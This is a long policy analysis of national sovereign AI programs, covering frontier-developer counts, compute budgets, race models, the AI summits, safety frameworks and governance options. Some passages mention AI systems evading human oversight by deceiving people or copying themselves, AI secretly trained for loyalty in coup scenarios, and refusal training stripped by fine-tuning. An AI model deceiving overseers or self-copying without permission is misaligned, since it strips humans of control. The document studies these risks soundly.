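If a frontier developer is one whose best model scores within ten points of the leader's, there are three, all American. If the threshold were lowered to half the leader's score, Moonshot and probably more American companies would qualify, but Mistral would not.

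Mistral's Large 4 is much weaker in science than in office work, scoring 13.0 out of 100 compared with 40.6, by Raschka's calculation. The index is mainly in English, as Artificial Analysis acknowledges, so it leaves out the local-language skills that many national programs value most. This makes it a poor guide to whether a national model is useful, though it can still indicate whether the model's developer is at the frontier.

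Scores from different versions of the index aren't directly comparable. Mistral Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3.2 in early October, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). It scored 26 on version 5 a few weeks later, mostly because the tests had become harder.

South Korea's Motif 3 therefore has to be compared with models from August. Kim (2026) reports that it scored 47 on version 4.1.1, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the leader at the time, Claude Opus 5, 63 on the same version. Motif 3 scored about 75 percent as high as the leader, and it would have needed 60 points to meet the Korean contest's goal of 95 percent. In October, Downing (2026) reported that Mistral's Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China. If so, Motif 3 would have scored less than 38 on the October version.

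Even the count of leading developers changes quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six developers with a model above 50 points in July, up from two in early June. Four were American (Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta) and two were Chinese (Moonshot and Z.ai). Google was not among them but ranked third by November. The research group Epoch AI, which has its own capability index, has a stricter list. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had made all of the top ten models in its *Models*.

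### Counting by training compute

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a convenient line for counting developers by training compute. Most models from sovereign programs fall below it, including Apertus (6.3 × 10²⁴), Falcon-180B (3.8 × 10²⁴) and SK Telecom's A.X K1 (2 × 10²⁴).

Mistral Large 4 has probably crossed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Its chips could perform that many in about a month at 40 percent of their maximum speed, and 商傳媒 reports that training took about two months, for a total of roughly 2 × 10²⁵. The chips may have run less efficiently, so the true figure could be closer to 10²⁵. Either way, Mistral is the one developer that this measure clearly adds.

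But passing 10²⁵ operations is no longer strong evidence that a developer is at the frontier. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above that threshold by June 2025, and it estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 that summer. Large 4 used perhaps 4 percent as much. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest known training run of 2025, no model from a sovereign program would pass. The leading developers' runs have probably grown since then. These companies no longer publish their figures, which makes training compute the hardest of the three measures to apply.

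### Counting by months behind the leader

Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, but no model since has stayed first for much longer than three months. It is therefore reasonable to count a developer as a frontier developer if it is no more than three months behind the lead. The Chinese companies are further behind than that on average, but a seven-month limit would include the best of them.

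Dating the models from sovereign programs is harder, because their developers usually compare them with whatever makes a good headline. The comparisons in the earlier sections give a rough idea:

| Model | Release | Roughly matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B (UAE) | September 2023 | GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | 10 months |
| Mixtral 8x7B (France) | December 2023 | GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | 13 months |
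| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | 14 months |
| LLM-jp-4 (Japan) | April 2026 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 23 months |

If anything, these gaps are underestimates, because Falcon was behind GPT-3.5 in coding, Llama 3.1 70B was not the best American model of its time, and LLM-jp-4 beat GPT-4o only on some tests.

Motif 3 came closer, scoring 47 points in August, not far below the 51 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had scored in July on a nearly identical version of the index. If Chinese models trail by about seven months, Motif 3 was perhaps eight to twelve months behind the leader. Edaily reports that Artificial Analysis placed South Korea "a clear third" after the United States and China in August. Under a one-year limit, Motif would probably count as an addition, while Mistral's Mixtral would have just missed the cutoff in 2023.

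### Budgets and computing power

Much of the gap comes down to money. The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 percent of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed, according to CNAS, and outside the ten largest spenders a country's total is rarely more than a few hundred million dollars. American technology companies spend far more on data centers and equipment, as their annual results for 2024 already showed:

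| Spender | Period | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | Five years | 1.25 |
| Japan's budget for Noetra | Fiscal 2026 | 2.4 |
| South Korea's frontier project | 2027 | 3.5 |
| Meta, capital spending | 2024 | 39 |
| Alphabet, capital spending | 2024 | 52.5 |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had capital spending of more than $140 million a day, which matched the whole five-year IndiaAI budget about every nine days, and its spending has risen steeply since. The comparison overstates the gap somewhat because Alphabet's data centers also run its search engine, YouTube and a cloud business. But a company with that much hardware can assign a large part of it to a training run, while Sarvam had to apply for 4,096 chips.

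CNAS credits the United States and China with 90 percent of computing power, which shows the same imbalance. The figure comes from an Epoch AI survey of June 2025, so it misses the newest data centers. It also counts chips by the country they are in, regardless of who uses them. When OpenAI rents machines in Abu Dhabi, the UAE's share goes up even though no Emirati developer gains computing power.

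### How China got near-frontier developers

CNAS leaves China out of its index, but China shows what it has taken to produce developers close to the frontier.

Like Naver and LG in South Korea, some Chinese companies had trained very large models before ChatGPT. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, announced one with 260 billion parameters in December 2021. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), a spin-off from Tsinghua University, published a 130-billion-parameter model in August 2022.

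ChatGPT set off a rush among companies and investors in China. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, and Alibaba followed with its first Qwen model in April. Moonshot and DeepSeek started that year. By the summer there were so many competitors that the Chinese press wrote of a "war of a hundred models." This was the demonstration route, and as with Mistral in France, it mostly persuaded people in business.

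The Chinese state played a substantial part in the effort but did not organize it. It had published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Local governments subsidized computing, and state funds bought shares in companies such as Zhipu. In August 2023 the government began requiring companies to pass a review, which covered political content, before offering a chatbot to the public. Unlike South Korea, it did not pick a handful of teams and lend them chips. DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund owned by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, which had bought about 10,000 NVIDIA chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022.

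Training compute alone can't explain why DeepSeek succeeded. Its V3 model of December 2024, the base for R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb its training took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is slightly less than TII used for Falcon-180B, which came out 15 months earlier and was much weaker. Some of the difference in capability comes from general progress over those months. The rest probably comes from DeepSeek's engineers and the many experiments they could run on the company's own chips before the final training run.

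Chinese developers also had a home market without ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in China and the authorities block. Dozens of Chinese companies competed mainly with one another, while a French, Indian or Japanese company has to persuade customers to choose its model over OpenAI's. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also had large profits to invest. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud and AI over three years, about 15 times the public money in South Korea's frontier project.

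China had all of these advantages at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. South Korea is a somewhat useful comparison because it has no protected market but does have strong domestic internet companies, rich industrial groups and engineers who had trained large models before ChatGPT. Of all the countries with sovereign programs, it came closest to the frontier in August 2026. The UAE has plenty of money and chips on order but far fewer engineers.

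DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in July 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Fable 5 was available for only three days in June and again from July 1, and Kimi K3 came out on July 16. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but it must have trained the underlying model earlier. If distillation does account for part of China's progress, developers in other countries could use it too, at least until American companies get better at detecting it.

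### Why followers still matter

The number of developers at the frontier may stay at three or four for years as the frontier advances. But the number that can build a model as capable as today's best will grow steadily, because training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. A dangerous ability, such as finding thousands of unknown software flaws, will still be dangerous when the tenth developer acquires it.

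In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how fast this happens. They compared more than 200 results from language models built between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That gives a simple formula for how long a follower has to wait:

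delay = halving time × log₂(leader's cost ÷ follower's budget)

South Korea's science minister estimated that a model like Claude Mythos would need chips worth about $2.4 billion. Suppose another country can spend $150 million on chips, close to what South Korea first gave its contest. The leader's cost is 16 times the follower's budget, and 16 is 2⁴, so the cost has to halve four times:

4 × 8 months = 32 months

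If the count starts at the Mythos announcement in April 2026, that country could train a comparable model in about December 2028. The date would be December 2027 with the fastest plausible halving time and December 2030 with the slowest. Cheaper chips would bring these dates forward.

By the same formula, doubling the budget brings the date forward by only eight months. South Korea's move from a $350 million contest to a $3.5 billion frontier project would bring it forward by roughly 27 months, if both budgets went entirely to computing.

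These dates are rough because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, and the cost of reaching a given level of hacking ability may fall faster or slower. The calculation also assumes that the follower knows the better methods, which leading companies increasingly keep secret, and has people who can use them.

The price of running a model falls much faster than the price of training one. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the older GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index at about 15 percent of the cost per task. The cost of training such a model may not have fallen as far, because developers often spend more on training a small model so that it will be cheap to run.

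Most countries can download someone else's model instead of waiting to train their own. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't have trained on their questions. Either way, a dangerous ability would reach everyone through open weights well before the country in the example could train a model that had it, unless the leading open developers held back.

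A sovereign program therefore has little effect on when its country gets access to a given ability, but it adds another organization that can decide how to train a model with that ability, which safeguards to include and whether to publish the weights. This matters most if Alibaba, Meta and others stop releasing their best models, because everybody else could then end up downloading models from a national program.

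### A model of the race

More developers could also make the leaders less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shows how this could happen using a mathematical model.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

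A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team can gain by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. That equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

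If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level. Cutting safety a little raises the chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, but it also makes a win more dangerous. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning anyway, so it has less to lose from being reckless. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), and the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

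or zero if μ is at least en.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks.

If every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to that gap divided by e, again capped at 1, which is just low enough that the second team gains nothing by taking more risks.

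The table shows what their formulas give for the probability of disaster at e = 0.5:

| What teams know | μ | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| Nothing | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability | 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| Everyone's capability | 6 | 8.1% | 18.7% | 32.8% |

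When cutting corners gives a large advantage (μ = 1), adding teams makes a disaster more likely in every case. When skill matters more (μ = 6), the effect can disappear or reverse. If teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is less likely to come first among five. Armstrong and colleagues point out this reversal, but each extra team also leads the others to choose a lower safety level, and with ten teams the risk is higher than with two.

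Enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams. With five teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, and μ = 1, halving enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the risk from 60 to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of μ and e. In the model, there is also a single finish line, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release AI models every few months, and governments can regulate them.

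Today's industry most resembles the case in which all developers know one another's capabilities, because testing companies publish rankings within days of each release. In July 2026, the top three developers on the Artificial Analysis index were within three points of one another. In the model, developers take few precautions when the lead is that narrow.

But in this case, adding a developer that everyone knows is far behind changes nothing, because it doesn't affect the gap between first and second place. The table assumes that each new team is as likely to win as the others, which isn't true of a team with Mistral's or Sarvam's resources. The model gives good reason to worry about a fourth or fifth company that matches OpenAI, but very little reason to worry about another national AI model that is two years behind.

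### Adding up separate risks

Followers matter more if any developer can cause a disaster, not just the winner. Suppose each of n developers has the same probability p of causing one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2 percent:

| Developers | Chance of at least one disaster |
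|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 21 | 34.6% |

The last row is far too pessimistic because it counts every project in the CNAS index that trains models from scratch, and those models can't do what a frontier model can. With three leaders at 2 percent each and ten followers at 0.2 percent each, the combined figure is 7.7 percent, compared with 5.9 percent for the leaders alone.

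The developers' risks aren't independent either. Many use the same methods, training data and base models. IFM trained K2 Horizon partly on text from Qwen and GPT-OSS, so a hidden flaw in those models could have passed into it. Shared flaws tend to make failures happen together, which reduces the chance that at least one developer has a disaster. In the extreme case, where one fails only if all do, that chance stays at 2 percent however many developers there are, but a disaster would happen at all of them at once.

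Developers also learn from one another, so a serious accident at one company would probably make the rest more careful and lower later risks. Competition raises risk. If ten rivals push each other's risk from 2 to 3 percent a year, their combined annual risk rises from 18 to 26 percent. The calculation is useful mainly for showing how small risks per developer add up.

### The case against too few developers

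Many people find the prospect of a single frontier developer more alarming than a race, because whoever controlled the only advanced AI could have enormous power over everyone else. Reducing the number of developers may therefore not reduce the danger.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out an extreme version of this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the help of soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check, and the danger is greatest if a small group has sole access to the best systems or has secretly trained them to be loyal to it. Among other remedies, they propose giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems, so that none is far ahead of the others.

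A milder version doesn't require a coup. Kan and colleagues write that access to frontier models is now "at the mercy of" Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government, and they think both companies may eventually stop selling outsiders access to their best models. A bank without such a model might then have to compete with a bank that has one.

Adding developers only helps if they answer to different governments. All three developers at the top of the November ranking are American, and in June 2026 the US government restricted access to models from two American companies within two weeks. A fourth American company would increase competition but would still be subject to the US government. A French or Korean company would not be, although it would still need American chips.

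A new developer also has to come close to the leaders to act as a check on them. A model two years behind the frontier protects its users from a complete cutoff, but it can't stop anyone from misusing a far better one. However, the race model predicts that the leaders will be less careful when a competitor gets that close. National developers can also concentrate power at home. If a government owns the only capable model in the country and the data centers that run it, its citizens may have less protection than if they were using a foreign company's service.

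Which danger is worse depends on how much safety developers give up when a rival is close behind, and on how much power a clear lead would bring. Nobody has measured either well. If a lead of a few months is worth little, a few more developers under other governments would be a safeguard that adds little risk, since nobody would have much reason to cut corners to stay ahead. If such a lead is decisive, both dangers grow.

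So far the sovereign programs have hardly affected either one, because their models are too far behind. South Korea's frontier project could be the first to change that. Even if it meets its goal of matching the best Chinese open models, it would still be well behind the three American leaders. It would do more to give Koreans an alternative than to threaten anyone's lead.

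## What the spread of programs has done to safety agreements

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. In February 2026, 90 countries endorsed a declaration on AI that does not contain the word "risk." National AI programs contributed to this change, mainly because France and India hosted summits while trying to attract investment and promote their own developers. American policy and the growing number of countries taking part also contributed.

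### Four summits

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Warning of "catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Plan for a network of safety institutes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Plan to define thresholds |
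| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs, without the US and Britain | No concrete measures |
| Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | No mention |

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, a year after ChatGPT's release. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the participants warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised shared research and national policies on risk, but placed no limits on developers.

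Six months later in Seoul, ministers were more specific. They named two severe risks: a model could help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. France, India, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the UAE joined the statement, which appears in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

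The Paris declaration contained no thresholds. Its signatories agreed instead to start a platform for public-interest AI, do more about AI's environmental impact, and study its effect on jobs. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, although researchers still discussed it at side events.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration and gave different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," as GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports. The American government also disliked the declaration's references to diversity and the environment. Britain officially objected that the text was unclear about global governance and said too little about national security. The University of Oxford's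 *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* instead attributes Britain's refusal to its alignment with the United States and its preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

Both countries endorsed the Delhi declaration a year later, as did China. The declaration covers skills, access to computing, energy use, science and economic growth. A short section on security recommends "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of testing tools. The endorsers also promised to respect "national sovereignty," a phrase absent from the Bletchley and Seoul texts. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers. They could agree partly because the text required so little of them. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments."

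### Why the agenda moved

In May 2024, eight months before Trump returned to office, the leaders in Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", a theme France had chosen itself. The Trump administration's hostility to safety rules therefore can't have been the first cause of the shift away from safety, though it is the most obvious explanation.

French ambitions were an important reason. According to CSIS, President Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and attract money to France's AI industry, and left the summit with the €109 billion in investment pledges. His government had already argued for Mistral's interests in the AI Act negotiations. Other European leaders had similar aims. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €50 billion of EU money alongside €150 billion from private investors. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes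 innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) finds that EU leaders had made competition their main focus.

The summits also became much larger. Britain limited its meeting to about 100 people from some 30 countries, while the Paris summit drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. Most of the new countries had no company that could build a dangerous model, so they had more to say about getting access to AI than about restricting it. Their presence would have changed the agenda even if no government had funded a national model.

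None of these accounts blames sovereign AI programs as a whole. South Korea shows that having a national developer doesn't necessarily make a government lose interest in safety. It already had several companies training large models when it co-hosted the summit that produced the most detailed statement on severe risks. But a host that wants to attract investors to its AI industry has a reason not to spend a three-day summit discussing disasters.

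### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made their own commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. They promised that before the Paris summit they would publish safety frameworks explaining how they would identify and control severe risks. Each framework had to define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

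The original signatories included G42 and TII from the UAE, Mistral from France and Naver from South Korea. G42 and Naver published frameworks, but Mistral and TII had not done so by late 2025. At that time, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI, compared the twelve frameworks that existed. It scored each against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table shows the scores as percentages.

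| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest) | 34 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 |
| G42 | 24 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 |
| Median of the twelve | 18 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 |
| Naver | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Its framework sets capability thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and requires stronger safeguards and security when a model reaches one. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write the framework, so the high rank is not fully independent.

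Naver's framework is vaguer. The company plans to test its most advanced models every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. There is no agreed way to measure a sixfold increase, so Naver can decide for itself when the early test is due.

All twelve frameworks were weak on the central question of how much risk the company would accept. None scored even 25 percent for defining this, and most used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote, so a good score doesn't prove that a company keeps its promises.

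In a broader assessment in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Mistral last of nine companies, with an F and 0.33 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had seven outside experts grade the companies on evidence gathered up to June 3. The experts told Mistral to publish a full safety framework and criticized its leaders for playing down the dangers of frontier AI. Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, which probably lowered its score.

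A national champion isn't necessarily less careful than other developers. The American company xAI and China's DeepSeek also received an F, and neither depends on a government for its position. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally, in some cases because competitors might not pause. These changes matter more for severe risks than Mistral's missing document, since the American companies' models are far more capable.

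Mistral and TII might argue that the Seoul commitments don't apply to them. The text covers only "frontier AI," defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and neither company has such a model. But their signing would then be odd, and when Mistral announced its September 2026 funding, it promised to make open-weight AI "the technology frontier."

The larger gap is that most of the developers that governments now pay to build national models have never made these promises. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American research group that tests AI models, names all 20 signatories. They do not include MBZUAI, which built the UAE's strongest model; LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif in South Korea; Sarvam in India; or SoftBank and Preferred Networks in Japan.

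### Legal duties and conditions on public money

European law may achieve what the Seoul promise did not. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, and Mistral signed it. For models with "systemic risk," signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. They must consider the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and decide in advance what level of each they will accept.

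Training Mistral Large 4 probably took enough computing to put it in this group, so Mistral would have to give the AI Office a framework even if it never published one in full. Legal deadlines seem to have more effect than summit promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that five American companies published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in the EU and the United States approached.

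Governments could also make safety a condition of funding, but South Korea, India and Japan appear to have done little of this.

In South Korea's contest, safety was one of seven subjects in a set of government tests worth 15 of the 100 points. If the subjects counted equally, safety was worth about 2 points. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to manage the risks of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SK Telecom's A.X K1 used about a fiftieth of that in training, but the planned frontier project's 10,000 Vera Rubin chips could reach the threshold within a few months.

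India made "safe and trusted AI" one of the seven parts of the IndiaAI Mission and announced a safety institute on the same day as its call for national models. But it gave this part only about ₹20 crore, or 0.2 percent of the mission's budget. In Japan, yearly outside tests of Noetra's model will help officials decide whether the project is worth continuing, a separate question from whether the model is safe to release.

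Weak safety conditions have done little harm so far because the models are not very capable. They would be a more serious mistake in South Korea's frontier project, where the government will own shares and could require tests before release at almost no extra cost.

### The network of safety institutes

The leaders in Seoul also promised to connect their government AI safety institutes, which test models and study their dangers. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and China were not among them, so the network began without two of Asia's main sovereign programs and the Gulf's largest spender.

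The members soon began to drop the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

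The network's new name describes a narrower purpose. In Seoul, the leaders had imagined institutes that would share information about models' risks, monitor accidents and help align national policies. The network now concentrates on measuring what models can do. That is less than the leaders promised but still useful, because governments can't agree on a threshold if their tests give different results.

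The work may also appeal to countries with sovereign programs, because safeguards often fail more easily in languages that a developer has tested less. Members have run joint tests in several such languages. A government that wants a model to work well in Malay or Swahili also has reason to check that it refuses dangerous requests in those languages. However, the network can't stop a release, and it depends on developers for early access to their models.

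### Catastrophic risk in sovereignty debates

In a memo that Stanford FSI published after a workshop in June 2026, researchers from Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, conclude that catastrophic risks have rarely been central to debates about AI sovereignty. Middle powers and emerging economies worry more about foreign companies taking their data and profits, a few firms controlling the market, and political subordination to the United States or China. Many see AI-assisted biological attacks and AI systems acting out of control as remote risks.

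The June order reinforced this focus on dependence, because people abroad saw it mainly as an American "kill switch."

The memo draws on the organizers' research and on discussion among invited experts, so it's better evidence of what informed people observe than of how common each worry is. South Korea's case partly contradicts the memo, because ministers there were alarmed by what Claude Mythos could do. They responded by funding more Korean models, so greater awareness of the danger can lead to more national programs as easily as to more support for an agreement.

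The researchers expect attitudes to change if powerful models spread and cause harm across borders, for example through attacks on power grids. Governments would then have stronger reasons to cooperate, but the models would already be in wide use by then.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

Acting late is especially harmful with open-weight models, because the developer can't switch off copies that others have downloaded or strengthen their safeguards. By contrast, Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours in June and strengthen its safeguards before bringing it back, because every copy ran on servers that it or its partners controlled.

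Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can delete the original files and release a safer version, but it can't change or remove the copies. It usually doesn't know who has them. A government could order websites to stop hosting the files, though anyone with a copy could upload them again in another country.

Safeguards don't solve the problem either. A user who runs the model on private machines can leave out any classifier. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is harder to avoid, but users can remove much of it by fine-tuning. Researchers did this to several open models in 2023 with only 100 examples, which is far less work than teaching a model Burmese.

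National programs publish the weights of many of their models, and South Korea even required its contestants to do so. Published weights can't be withdrawn, which protects a ministry from losing access to a model but also prevents the developer from recalling one that proves unsafe.

For now, recalling a national program's model would achieve little, because stronger Chinese models are already available to download. If a national program came close to the frontier, the decision to publish its weights would matter much more. It makes sense to check a model's safety before publication. A developer can, for example, offer a new model through an API for a few months while a safety institute tests it, and release the weights only if the tests find no serious problems.

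### Access in exchange for safety commitments

Under one proposal, the United States would guarantee a partner country access to frontier models. In return, the partner would accept duties such as securing its data centers, reporting serious incidents and testing its own models before release. The partner would have less need to race to develop frontier models itself, and both governments would know more about the risks.

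The bargain could appeal to governments that can't afford the alternative. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), advises leaders to put access to the best models ahead of owning every model and data center. It notes that the UAE has already accepted conditions in return for American computing power.

The main objection is that few governments trust an American guarantee. Britain, one of the closest US allies, lost access in June and could not get an exemption. CNAS had noticed the underlying problem in February, when the Trump administration was offering to help countries build "sovereign" AI with American technology, even though many of them wanted to reduce their dependence on it.

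A guarantee can rest on mutual dependence instead of trust. The United States needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory chips and access to large markets such as India, so these countries could respond if it broke a guarantee. Stanford FSI warns that such leverage may work only once, because the other side will then look for new suppliers. Countries with nothing the United States badly needs don't have this leverage.

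The reply is good enough for perhaps a dozen countries. But in the UAE, the United States used its bargaining power mainly to keep chips away from China, and a similar deal elsewhere might do just as little for safety. A partner that thinks catastrophic risks are unlikely might also sign an agreement and then ignore it, much as Mistral and TII did after Seoul.

### Pooled projects among middle powers

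Another idea is for middle powers to pool their money, chips and purchasing power. The most ambitious version is a "third stack," a set of open models and varied hardware that depends on neither the United States nor China. Tanner and colleagues favor a looser arrangement they call "managed interdependence." Each government would identify where it depends on other countries, use several suppliers, and agree on technical standards with its partners so that it could switch suppliers.

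Pooling would help most with cost. According to the formula in the previous section, four countries with equal budgets could train a model of a given ability 16 months sooner together than separately. Pooling could also help with safety, because a joint project would need one framework and one set of tests instead of four of each.

Joint projects are difficult because each government wants the developer, the jobs and the data center at home. Even South Korea, which had to coordinate only its own teams, first divided its chips among rivals and did not decide to pool them until a year later. Washington could weaken a coalition by offering its members separate deals. A joint project that reached the frontier would also add a competitor to the race.

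Supporters can answer that countries don't have to start with a model. They can buy and test AI together, and European governments already share supercomputers through EuroHPC. Common purchasing rules would also let them demand safety frameworks from suppliers, including their own national champions. Even the combined AI budgets of Japan, South Korea and India are small next to those of the leading American companies, so racing is less of a worry than it looks. Joint testing and purchasing seem worth trying, but a joint frontier model is much less likely to succeed because countries would disagree over where to build it.

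### An agreement among the leaders first

The remaining proposal starts with the countries and companies that could cause the greatest harm. The United States and China would agree on rules for their own developers, such as tests before release, warnings about serious incidents, or conditions for a pause. Other countries could join later. Since dangerous abilities usually appear first in the leading developers' models, an agreement between these two countries could cover most of the immediate risk.

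The United States and China began to talk about AI in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary said that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

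Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would back one. The Future of Life Institute points out that all three want other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone can check. None has defined what would start or end a pause.

Critics from smaller countries have a strong case that an agreement between two powers would set rules for everyone and might serve those powers by keeping newcomers out. Smaller countries would have little reason to obey. A developer outside the agreement could also publish an equally capable model a year or two later, and nobody could recall it.

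Supporters of safety agreements reply that a delay of a year or two is valuable. Software companies could use it to fix the flaws that a model like Mythos finds, and governments could negotiate with the next group of developers. Most national programs also rely on American chips or on Chinese and American open weights, so rules for the leading developers would affect what these programs can build. Chinese participation is therefore essential, but Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments.

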